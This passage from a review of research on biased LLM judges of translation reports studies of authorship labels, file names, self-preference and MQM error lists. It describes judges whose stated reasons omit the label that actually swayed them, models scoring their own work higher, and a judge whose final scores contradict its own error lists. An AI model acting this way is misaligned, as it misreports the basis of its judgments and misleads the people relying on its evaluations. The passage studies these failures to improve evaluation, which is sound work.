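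Both papers rank the authorship labels with experts first, then humans, LLMs and unknown sources, but the evidence for the full ranking is limited. Only GPT-4o saw the "expert" label, and only on the Reddit answers, where that label gained 18 points over "unknown". The "human" label gained 7 points over "unknown". No pair compared an expert label directly with a human one, so the papers' placing of experts above humans rests on comparing these two gains.

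GPT-4o favored "LLM" over "unknown" by 4 points in both sets of texts, which could be a net change of only four verdicts in each. Even if exactly four verdicts changed, all in the same direction, a label equally likely to push a verdict either way would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. The human label's lead over "LLM" has much better support, because all six judges showed it on the stories and several of the shifts were large.

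Neither paper reports results without labels, so the shifts don't show the effect of either label on its own. A human label may have helped a story, an LLM label may have hurt it, or both. Haverals and Martin's experiment included an unlabelled condition and showed both effects. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered GPT-4's share by about 20 points and false human labels raised it by about 15.

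### Reasons that leave out the label

The judges almost never mentioned authorship in their reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, the cue acknowledgment rate was zero for every label, model and dataset. In the six-judge experiment, it never exceeded 2% for the human and LLM labels. The judges justified their choices by citing the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text.

A rate near zero can be consistent with honest explanations, because it counts every reason, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. If a label changes 6 verdicts in 100, an honest judge might mention it in about 6% of its reasons. The near-zero rate on the Reddit answers is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are misleading. Gemma's results on the stories are much stronger evidence, because swapping the human and LLM labels changed at least 45 of its 100 verdicts, but only 1.5% of its reasons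 mentioned the labels.

The prompt also discouraged mentions of the authorship label. Its request for "a brief explanation of why this response is better" invites comments on the text, and the output format placed the choice before the reason, so the model had already chosen when it wrote its explanation. A different prompt might have produced more mentions, though a model may not be able to identify what influenced it.

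The same models did mention labels in other cases. On the Reddit answers, Qwen referred to the author's education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label influences it, whether the mentions are frequent or rare.

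DeepSeek openly cited the author's nationality when it rejected the statement about Taiwan. This may be because models mention a label when it sounds like a legitimate reason for their judgment. An author's education sounds relevant to a factual answer, and nationality may sound relevant to a political opinion, but machine authorship sounds like a less legitimate reason for calling a story worse.

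Explanations can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had LLM judges compare two summaries of a document, one by an LLM and one by older software that extracts sentences. They ran each comparison once without labels and once with the labels swapped. When the verdict was the same both times, they measured how far the explanation had changed and whether it had moved closer to a description of the false label. They report substantial shifts of this kind. The labels affected the explanations even though summaries, like translations, can be checked against a source.

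Someone auditing a translation evaluator could easily miss this bias. Even if labeling a text as machine-translated made the evaluator more likely to call a sentence stiff, searching its comments for the word "machine" would probably find little. Comparing comments written with and without the label is a better check.

### An author's name in the file name

In late 2026, Sergey Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, tested how much an author's name in the file name affects the scores given by three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (*Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov 2026). He asked for a single mark from 0 to 10 for quality of writing, with no explanation.

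The researcher began with four texts he had written himself: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an economics exam question and part of a book for general readers. The file name was either "Document.md" or one that included a name, such as "Document_from_Sergey.md". The other names were Chen, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each judge marked every combination of text and file name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 marks.

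Popov reports differences between groups of file names, from which one can calculate how much each name changed the average mark compared with plain "Document.md":

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Names of LLMs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

The author names had cue effects in the strict sense. Human names raised all three judges' average marks. LLM names lowered Gemini's marks, hardly changed GPT's and raised Claude's as much as the human name "Sergey" did.

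Claude's averages hide large differences between texts. By the same calculation, "Sergey" raised its mark for the chess article by about 0.8 points but changed its mark for the teaching assignment by only 0.02. The other names also raised the chess article's mark, so Claude may have reacted more to the plain file name than to any author. An evaluator still receives a file name when no author is named, and "Document.md" may not be neutral.

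Four texts by one person could be unusual, so Popov ran a second study. The same three models wrote texts for 30 briefs, which gave him 90 academic texts, essays and reports. He added "Catherine" and a version number to the set of file names, making eight, and each judge marked each text 12 times under each name, for 25,920 marks in total. All three judges now gave higher marks under human names than under LLM names, by 0.11 points for GPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. Marks were higher under the human names in all 30 briefs for GPT and Gemini, and in 26 for Claude.

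Popov then asked how much of the label bias was the same for every text. The effect $e$ of label $\ell$ on text $d$ has two parts,

$$e_{d\ell} = a_\ell + c_{d\ell}, \qquad \text{persistent share} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(c)}$$

where $a_\ell$ is the label's average effect across texts and $c_{d\ell}$ is what remains for this particular text. A share of 100% would mean that each label had the same effect on every text. For the 90 texts, after a correction for random variation between runs, the persistent share was 64% for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude.

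In Popov's figures, the text-specific part of the bias was at least as large as the persistent part in Claude. In the other two judges it was smaller, but still more than a third of the total. Popov's description of the text-specific part as at least as important as the persistent one therefore fits only Claude. A test that reports only an average effect would miss much of the bias, especially in Claude.

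The file name's effect also depended on how the name reached the model. The service that connected Popov to the models removed the names of uploaded files, so he put them in the prompt as text. He then used other setups to check one case, the exam answer with "Claude" in the file name. In the main study, the name raised Claude Sonnet's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov supplied the same text through Anthropic's own software, the marks were 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When the model opened an actual file, the name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

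This was an informal check with one text, and the surrounding software differed in several ways, but the same name had effects of +0.69, +0.01 and −0.28. A result from one evaluation pipeline may not hold in another, even with the same model.

### Why the sizes differ so much

| Experiment | What the judge did | Human label against LLM label | Largest effect described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | rated agreement from 0 to 1 | higher by less than 0.01 | 0.24 lower on political topics ("a person from China") |
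| Saraf and colleagues | picked the best of three posts and rated each | not tested | 50 points in choices, 12 in ratings |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | picked the better of two texts | chosen more often, by 7 to 45 points for stories | 74 points ("educated") |
| Popov | gave a mark from 0 to 10 | 0.11 to 0.13 higher for 90 texts | 0.85 between two file names on one text |

The three experiments that compared human and LLM labels mostly agree on the direction, since human labels did better. The sizes look incompatible, but a small bias in marks can produce a large one in choices. Suppose a judge marks two equally good texts and chooses the one with the higher mark. The human label is worth $G$ points more than the LLM label, and each mark varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Swapping the labels then changes how often the judge picks a given text by

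$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-6.1 Sol, $G$ was 0.11, and the spread of its marks in Popov's first study implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.15. The formula gives 40 percentage points. A bias of about 1% of the scale could therefore cause a shift as large as most of those in the story comparisons.

The shift is smaller for real pairs because the two texts differ in quality, and a model that compares them directly may not work this way. Still, the calculation shows why the raw figures are not enough to conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol is less biased than Gemma.

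The disagreement also looks larger than it is because Popov compares his average effect with Saraf and colleagues' largest. He notes that his effects, which average 0.1 to 0.2 points, are much smaller than their 12-point shift in ratings, which would be 1.2 points on his scale. His own largest difference, 0.85 points between two file names on the book excerpt, isn't far from theirs.

The labels also differed. "Claude" and "Gemini" have reputations, and "a person from China" suggests particular opinions, whereas "a person" gives the judge almost no information. Marioriyad and colleagues showed their judges two opposite labels side by side, which draws attention to the contrast, while Popov showed one file name at a time.

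Results also conflict on whether models are more biased than people. The models in Haverals and Martin's test shifted two and a half times as much as people did. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people and LLM judges both trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly stable across source labels when they assessed comments containing logical fallacies, and that people were more easily influenced. The task may explain the difference, because a judge can find a fallacy in the text, while style is largely a matter of taste. The models in the fallacy study were also newer than many of the others, but Popov's were newer still and did react to names.

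### What the experiments can't say about translation

None of the four experiments gave the judge a source text that would reveal a wrong date or a missing sentence. Having such a factual check might protect a translation evaluator, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that it does. Human labels had a smaller effect on Reddit answers than on stories, which suggests some protection. However, when the labels in *The Silent Judge* gave the year of writing instead of the author, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on the answers and 16 on the stories. Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that an old score lowered marks for factual answers more than for creative writing.

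The human passages in Haverals and Martin's experiment came from Barbara Wright's published English translation of Queneau, and the labels credited her. But the judges were choosing which passage better matched a style and never saw the French, so their preference for the human label doesn't show how they would have judged her accuracy.

The judges were also never told that a text was raw machine output, machine output corrected by a person, or the work of a certified translator, though these labels matter most in the translation industry. "Expert" is the closest to "certified translator", but the evidence for its effect comes from one model choosing between Reddit answers. A translator's nationality could matter for a different reason than it did in Germani and Spitale's experiment. An evaluator told that an English translation is by someone from China might expect unidiomatic English and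 so judge the text unidiomatic. Popov's results only faintly suggest this. Claude and Gemini scored texts attributed to "Chen" about 0.05 points lower than those attributed to "Sergey", and GPT scored them the same.

If the human preference in Popov's second study carried over to translation unchanged, it would amount to about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, or half a minor error under WMT's 2026 rules. Random variation would hide a difference that small in a single segment but not in an average over a thousand segments, where most of the text-specific bias would also cancel out. That bias would not cancel out when an agency marks one freelancer's test piece, because there is only one text.

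## Evaluators scoring their own translations

An LLM that scores translations may have produced some of them itself. Self-preference is an LLM's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because an LLM that gives its own translations high scores may be the best translator, or it may give all translations high scores.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting a trusted judgment of the same text from the judge's score. If an evaluator gives its own translations 90 on average and experts give them 84, the excess is 6 points. To rule out general generosity, one also needs the excess for other systems' translations:

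$$\text{self-preference} = (J_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{own}}) - (J_{\text{other}} - E_{\text{other}})$$

where $J$ is the evaluator's average score and $E$ is the experts'. If the evaluator is also 4 points above the experts on other systems' translations, only 2 of the 6 points are self-preference.

Those 2 points could come from the text, which may contain phrases the model often uses or mistakes it fails to detect. They could also come from a note in the prompt saying that the translation is the model's own. Four recent studies measured how evaluators score their own or related models' translations, and none told the evaluator who had translated the text.

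### Translating and scoring Bemba

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate the same texts and score all three versions from 1 to 6. They concentrated on languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and used 200 texts for each direction. For each text they converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated

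$$\text{bias} = \text{rank the model gives itself} - \text{average rank the other two give it}$$

A negative value means the model ranks itself better than the other two models rank it. The researchers chose the three models partly using official human rankings from WMT, but they measured the bias against the other two models' rankings, not people's.

Developers also use LLMs to write the source texts for a test, which can introduce another bias. To separate this bias from the scoring bias, Xu and colleagues first had the models only score, using human-written source texts from the FLORES collection. Then they had each model write source texts and used MetricX-QE, a trained metric, to score the translations. Finally, each model did both jobs. The table gives the average bias for translation into English.

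| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the source texts, MetricX-QE scored | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the source texts and scored | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the models both translated and scored, each ranked its own translations first. Claude gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 both ranked Claude's last, at 1.56 and 1.78 respectively.

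Only Claude's figures fully fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the bias from writing the source texts and the bias from scoring the translations compound. Models were more biased when they did both than when they only wrote the texts, but Gemini and GPT were most biased when they only scored. The comparison is rough because the source texts differed.

Repetitive writing seems to cause part of the bias from writing the texts. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same phrases at least ten times. When the researchers kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts, the bias under MetricX-QE was −0.170 for Gemini, −0.195 for GPT and +0.045 for Claude. With the least varied quarter, it was −0.240, −0.296 and −0.205, respectively.

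Using other models as the standard makes self-preference look larger than it is. Suppose three systems are equally good, and a neutral evaluator gives each an average rank of 2. If the other two evaluators always put themselves first, they give the neutral one's translations an average rank of 2.5. Its bias then comes out at −0.5, although it has none. If all three favour themselves equally, a third of the measured bias comes from the peers. (Xu and colleagues allow ties, so the exact share in their data will differ.)

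The scoring bias differed greatly by translation direction. For translations out of English, it was only −0.11 for Gemini and slightly positive for GPT (0.05) and Claude (0.10). Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to distinctive patterns in the text models generate in languages they handle poorly. Those patterns can't explain the scoring bias on FLORES, where people wrote the source texts.

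A simpler explanation is that the models repeat their own misreadings. A model that reads the Bemba word for "Thursday" as "Tuesday" will probably misread it again when checking the translation. It then accepts its own mistake and marks another model's correct translation as wrong. This should happen less when the source is English, because the model understands the text it is checking against. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that large human evaluations would help separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

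On Chinese–English, all three models still gave their own translations the highest score, but by less than 0.1 points on the 6-point scale. Nearly all the translations scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a preference to appear.

### Comparisons with people and with a panel

Self-preference also occurs with widely spoken languages. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested it on translations into Chinese from English and Russian. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, compared pairs that included translations by slightly earlier models from their own series. Both chose their own series more often than human annotators and other LLMs did, whether judging faithfulness, fluency or style.

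The human comparison matters here because another judge, DeepSeek-R1, also ranked GPT-4o best of the six translation systems. GPT-4o's preference for its own translations was therefore partly deserved. Gao and colleagues describe the remaining preference as strong, but they plot it without giving numbers.

Asking the judges to choose between two translations may have amplified a small bias, as it can with authorship labels. They could declare a tie, but GPT-4o did so for only 2.2% of the English–Chinese pairs that people considered equally fluent.

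The effect was much smaller in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language company RWS. Each tested model translated English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google served as judges, scoring from 1 to 5 how well the meaning was preserved. Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two on the same text.

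Judges scored translations 0.025 points higher when the model came from their own maker, and 0.035 points higher, or about 0.9% of the scale, when it was the same model as the judge (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056). Most of the same-maker effect came from the Google judge. The benchmark averages three judges, so one judge's bias shrinks to a third of its size in the final score.

These judges compared English with English, so they had no foreign text to misread, and for most sentences the prompt also stated the meaning that had to be preserved. If repeated misreadings cause much of the bias in Xu and colleagues' study, the effect here should be small. The gap between the studies is also probably smaller than it looks, because one measured ranks and the other measured points.

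### Self-preference or a lenient judge?

The largest figures come from a system that translates Sanskrit verse into English. *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used two translation models from Google's Gemma family. One of them, Gemma 4, was also the internal judge, choosing between drafts and deciding which needed revision. An outside judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the finished translations. Both judges had the same prompt, and the researchers used the same weights to calculate MQM scores from their error lists.

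Across 12 versions of the system, each tested on about 1,000 verses, the Gemma 4 judge's average score was 1.94 to 6.79 points higher than GPT-4o mini's. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this gap self-preference, but Gemma 4 could equally be a more lenient judge. In terms of the formula above, they measured the judge's excess for its own family's translations, using GPT-4o mini's scores in place of the experts', but not its excess for other translations. If Gemma 4 would also score a DeepSeek translation 3 points higher than GPT-4o mini would, none of the 2.84-point gap for the simplest version of the system would be self-preference.

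The gap varied widely between versions, which constant leniency can't explain but selection partly can. The gap was largest, at 6.79 points, when the system produced five translations of each verse and kept the best. Presumably the Gemma judge chose the translation it scored highest, and the highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high.

Selection can have a large effect on scores. For five equally good translations, the highest score is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Going from one translation to the best of five raised the Gemma judge's average by 4.26 points and GPT-4o mini's by only 0.31, widening the gap between them by 3.95 points. Random variation with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, less than the penalty for one major error, would account for that increase.

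Other differences between versions are harder to explain. Adding a step in which an LLM fills in subjects that the Sanskrit leaves out widened the gap from 1.94 to 4.49 points. The Gemma judge may have scored the rewritten text higher than GPT-4o mini did, or there may have been another round of selection. The figures aren't enough to separate leniency, selection and self-preference, but they show that the judge that picks a translation shouldn't also supply its final score, even if it doesn't favor its own work.

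### Telling a judge that the work is its own

Chae and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, ran an experiment without translations that separated the effect of a label from that of the text. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Each model selected 20 elements as the most useful for one story, and repeated this to produce 30 sets. The ten models then judged all 300 sets.

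The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models wrote no stories, so the classifier could not have relied on their writing style.

In the blind part of the experiment, every judge scored every set three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own sets clearly lower than other models' sets.

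To account for such differences, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which estimates several influences on a score at once. It adjusts for how strict each judge is, how good each model's selections generally are, and which set the judge was scoring. Suppose a judge gives 4.0 on average and one model's sets usually score 0.5 above average, so the expected score is 4.5. If the judge made those sets itself and gives them 4.7, the extra 0.2 counts as self-preference.

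With all ten judges, the estimated self-preference was 0.181 points and statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. There is good reason to exclude such judges, because a judge that gives everything a 6 will appear to favour itself whenever other judges rate its sets below average.

The researchers also kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average was still 0.181, but the 95% interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes zero. This doesn't show that self-preference is absent. Estimated self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some may favour their own sets while others mark them down.

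For the labelled part, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs per judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and one of another model's sets that the judge had scored almost the same when blind. The averages differed by at most 0.25 points, and no single criterion differed by more than 1. The prompt described each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

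| Who really made the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the set. The effect on individual criteria was 0.57 points for how much the elements depended on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling and 0.29 for coherence. A second mixed-effects model estimated the effects of the label, the true source and their combination, and only the label had a reliable effect. The true source was unlikely to have one, because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already considered equal.

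All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six judges scored higher than in the blind condition under "own" and lower under "other". The next table shows examples of the different patterns.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 |
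| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 |

The "own" label may affect scores through more than favouritism. The prompt with that label also stated that the judge had earlier chosen these elements as the most useful for a story. A high score may therefore reflect consistency with that choice, much as a previous score can anchor a new one.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with research proposals, which are closer to ordinary text, and had another model rewrite them all in a uniform style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.116 points.

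### What a hidden author leaves behind

Blind self-preference nearly disappeared in the story experiment but not in the translation studies, probably because a translation contains the model's own phrasing and has a source text the model can misread. The story experiment's lists of ready-made sentences had neither. Chae and colleagues also suggest that a judge may be unable to recognise its own selections.

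*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also found blind self-preference in ordinary text. Each of eight judges, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Some of this gap again comes from the other judges moving their own answers up, but that effect is small with eight candidates. If all eight favoured themselves equally, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

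The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. Chae and colleagues cite work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. That fits the results on Bemba and Aymara, where the models struggle to tell good translations from bad ones.

For a system that reviews its own translations in a language it knows well, an "own" label is probably the larger risk. It shifted scores by about 7% of the scale for story elements and 2% for research proposals, compared with less than 1% for the blind effect in M-GATE. On a 100-point scale, 7% is almost the penalty for three minor errors under WMT's 2026 rules. The label's effect on translation scores could be quite different in size, since none of these studies tested it. The risk is greater when the system compares its own work with a rival's, because most judges also marked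 down whatever the prompt attributed to another model.

Many systems implicitly label a translation as the evaluator's own. If a model translates a text and then reviews the translation in the same conversation, the translation appears as the model's own earlier answer. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels, so it's uncertain how strongly a model reacts to this implicit one. Starting a new conversation with only the source and the translation removes the cue and takes little effort.

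For languages the model knows poorly, the larger risk is probably the bias that remains when the translation has no authorship label. A model that misreads a Bemba word while translating can misread it again while scoring, even in a new conversation. Gao and colleagues advise against using an evaluator from the same family as the translation system, and following that advice is worth the extra cost for these languages. A model from another developer may share some of the misreadings, so important texts still need a reviewer who reads Bemba.

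## Whether listing errors protects the score

An evaluator that follows MQM can take off points only for errors it names, so it seems much harder to bias than one that gives only a number. Anyone who reads German can confirm that "Tuesday" is a mistranslation of "Donnerstag", whoever the translator was. If an evaluator gives only a number, it can take five points off because of the translator's name, and nobody reading the score would know.

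For this argument to work, errors must be facts about the text that every careful evaluator would find, a rule must determine their severity, and the errors and their severities must determine the score. If all three conditions hold, a remark about the translator can't change the score.

A framing cue could influence which errors the evaluator finds, how severely it rates them, or what final score it gives. The earlier example, "The meeting begin on Tuesday at nine o'clok", scores −7 under WMT's rules, and the wrong weekday accounts for five of the seven points lost. The table shows how the same translation's score changes if the evaluator does one thing differently.

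| What the evaluator does differently | What the cue has influenced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | −7 |
| overlooks "begin" | errors noticed | −6 |
| overlooks the wrong weekday | errors noticed | −2 |
| also marks "at nine" as slightly awkward | errors noticed | −8 |
| calls the wrong weekday minor | severity | −3 |
| calls the two small mistakes major | severity | −15 |
| lists the same errors but states a score of −4 | final number | −4 |

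Labeling the wrong weekday a minor error removes more than half of the penalty, even though the list still contains every mistake. Someone checking the list will find three real errors and can object only to the severity label on the weekday error.

### Which errors the evaluator notices

Trained linguists agree on only about half of the errors in a good translation. Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement by error type on 2023 WMT data, counting a match only if both annotators chose the same type. Between human annotators, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions, 0.19 for awkward wording and 0.18 for grammar. It was only 0.14 for spelling, which should be the easiest type to agree on. Annotators may have overlooked spelling errors or labelled them as another type.

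The annotators rarely agreed even on which segments had no errors (0.10). Those segments were often several sentences long, so one minor objection was enough to cause a disagreement. On the 2025 data, which used the simpler ESA scheme, agreement was 0.47.

The label "machine translation" could lower a score by making the evaluator search harder for errors. Even if every error it listed were real, comparing the score with that of a translation labelled as human would be unfair.

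A model can also invent errors to fit an expectation. GPT-4o did this in Yang's grammar experiment when the prompt overstated the number of errors, even though it had to name each one.

The length of a text also affects how many errors an evaluator lists. Length is a property of the text rather than a framing cue, but it has no bearing on whether a particular sentence is correct. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) treated professionally edited translations in ten language pairs as free of errors. They scored the first segment of each document, then added the next four one at a time. The table shows how far scores had fallen by the fifth segment, on a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points. The ranges cover the different language pairs.

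| Evaluator | Kind | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, prompted with worked examples | LLM that lists errors | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted directly | LLM that lists errors | 1.8 to 8.5 |
| MetricX-24 | trained metric | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | trained metric | 1.5 to 5.6 |

For the first evaluator, this amounts to about 0.4 to 1.3 extra minor errors in four segments of added text. Zhang and colleagues consider the drops in score too large to come from real imperfections. It is hard to be sure, because Popov and colleagues' experts marked more than five errors per segment in translations they rated highly. The evidence of bias is better for the trained metrics. Long translations without errors were rare in MetricX's training data, and adjusting for length during training largely removed the effect.

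Domhan and Zhu (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Same evaluation, more tokens*. They gave three LLMs the same translations as single segments, whole documents and groups of five documents. The models listed fewer errors in total when they were given more text at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error reports averaged about 300 tokens per document when it got the whole document at once, compared with about 1,000 when it got the segments separately.

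The two results are compatible. A model might list one error in each of five segments when it sees them separately, but only three errors in total when it sees them together. The long text then scores lower than any single segment, even though the model has listed three errors instead of five.

Domhan and Zhu suggest that models may stop early because they are used to giving shorter answers. In a large collection of chats, 99% of responses were under 516 tokens. Showing the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time largely solved the problem. The models could evidently find more errors than they had been listing, so a cue could influence how long they keep looking.

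### How serious the errors are

People who find the same error may still disagree about its severity. In *LQM* (2026), which proposes a linguistically based version of MQM, annotators mostly marked the same stretches of text, with a span F1 of 0.82. On the stretches that both had marked, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for the broad error type but only 0.43 for severity. Annotators given the rule that a major error "disrupts the flow" must still judge how much disruption makes an error major.

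Models can also fail to apply a clear rule. In their ESA prompt, Almaghout and colleagues instructed the evaluator to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. They estimated that about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators consistently gave these a zero, while the LLMs gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate. The models may not have recognised the variety, or may have recognised it and ignored the rule.

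A simple model shows which errors a cue is most likely to affect. Suppose the evaluator forms an impression of how serious an error is and calls it major if the impression is above a certain threshold. The impression varies randomly between runs. Let $s$ be how far the error is above the threshold on average, and $\delta$ how far a flattering cue lowers the impression, both measured in standard deviations of that random variation. The cue then raises the average score by

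$$4\,\bigl[\Phi(s) - \Phi(s-\delta)\bigr]$$

where 4 is the difference in points between a major and a minor error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a weak cue, $\delta = 0.25$, the average rises by 0.39 points for an error exactly on the threshold but by only 0.07 for one two standard deviations above it. Clear errors are fairly safe, while borderline ones are not, and the low agreement on severity suggests that borderline errors are common.

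In any single run, the score moves by four points if the label changes and otherwise stays the same. Someone who compared one run with the cue and one without would usually see no difference and might conclude that the cue had no effect on the evaluator.

### From the list to the number

Listing errors protects a score from bias only to the extent that those errors determine the score. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this in MITRA-Swarm, their system for translating Sanskrit. Their outside judge, GPT-4o mini, had to list the errors in each translation and then calculate a score out of 100. The prompt included the formula and the points for each severity level.

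The judge's stated score differed from the score implied by its own error list in 96.4% of cases. The average gap was 16.37 points, more than the penalty for three major errors. The researchers then added three worked examples to the prompt and scored a subsample of 100 verses for each of their system's 12 versions. The stated score was still wrong in 79.3% of cases, by an average of 8.46 points.

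If the judge doesn't calculate its score from the list, it may base the score on an overall impression of the translation, which a translator's reputation or a client's opinion could easily affect. The experiment included no such cues, so it shows only that bias is possible. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do the sum correctly.

The worked examples affected more than the arithmetic. Scores for the same translations with and without them correlated at only 0.47. Random variation alone would probably have left the correlation above 0.9, since scores varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs with an unchanged prompt and by more than 5 points between verses. Worked examples are a legitimate way to explain a scoring standard, but a judge this sensitive to them could also be sensitive to other additions to the prompt.

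Bhardwaj and colleagues solved the arithmetic problem by ignoring the stated score and calculating one from the error list. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on WMT data from 2024. On a combined measure of agreement with human rankings, the model QwQ 32B reached 68.3 when a formula turned its error list into a score, and 68.1 when it generated the score directly.

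They also had a second model, Qwen2.5 32B, read the error lists and give the scores. The results were close to those Qwen2.5 achieved on its own, so it is unclear whether the lists contributed anything. A pipeline like this could show users a careful list of errors beside a score that has little to do with it. The same could happen under ESA.

### How far wording alone moves scores

A formula can't stop the rest of the prompt from influencing the list of errors. The most extensive recent evidence on how wording affects scores comes from Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They tested nine prompting strategies with four open models in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores. Translation was one of four tasks, and seven of the strategies applied to it, including adding examples, describing the judge as a professional translator,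 and writing the instructions in the language of the translation. The judges scored adequacy (whether the meaning survives), fluency and terminology, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5, without listing errors.

The table shows how much of the variation in translation scores was associated with each factor. The last column excludes the only data set with output from translation systems.

| Factor | All translations | Human translations only |
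|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Prompting strategy | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Combination of judge and strategy | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Language | 32.5% | 3.0% |

Prompting looks almost irrelevant in the first column because the translation systems were much better in some languages than in others. The prompt mattered more among the human translations, which differed less in quality, but those percentages are shares of a small total because most human translations scored near the maximum. The prompts also contained a reference translation, which gave the judges a firm basis for comparison and probably made their scores more consistent.

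The combination of judge and strategy mattered most among the human translations because the same change in strategy could raise a translation's score with one judge and lower it with another. Putting the instructions in the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. These averages seem to cover all four tasks, and Gemma's rise partly reflects its unusually low scores with the standard prompt. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so clumsy wording may also have affected the scores.

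An older study, *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Eger, 2024), included wording that comes closer to a framing cue. It combined 24 ways of stating the task with different output formats and reasoning instructions to make 720 templates. One version added "it's amazing!", another began with "I'm not sure about this one", and a third threatened to delete the model's program code.

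Leiter and Eger measured how well the resulting scores correlated with human ones, so their results don't show whether enthusiasm in the prompt raised the scores. If "it's amazing!" had added ten points to every score, the correlation would have stayed the same. They found that no tone worked best for every model. A dire warning appeared in 21.4% of the best prompts for TowerInstruct, a model built for translation, while three other models did well with a prompt that expressed curiosity. Asking for a score from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 100 could also change the ranking of the models considerably.

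### What a list protects against

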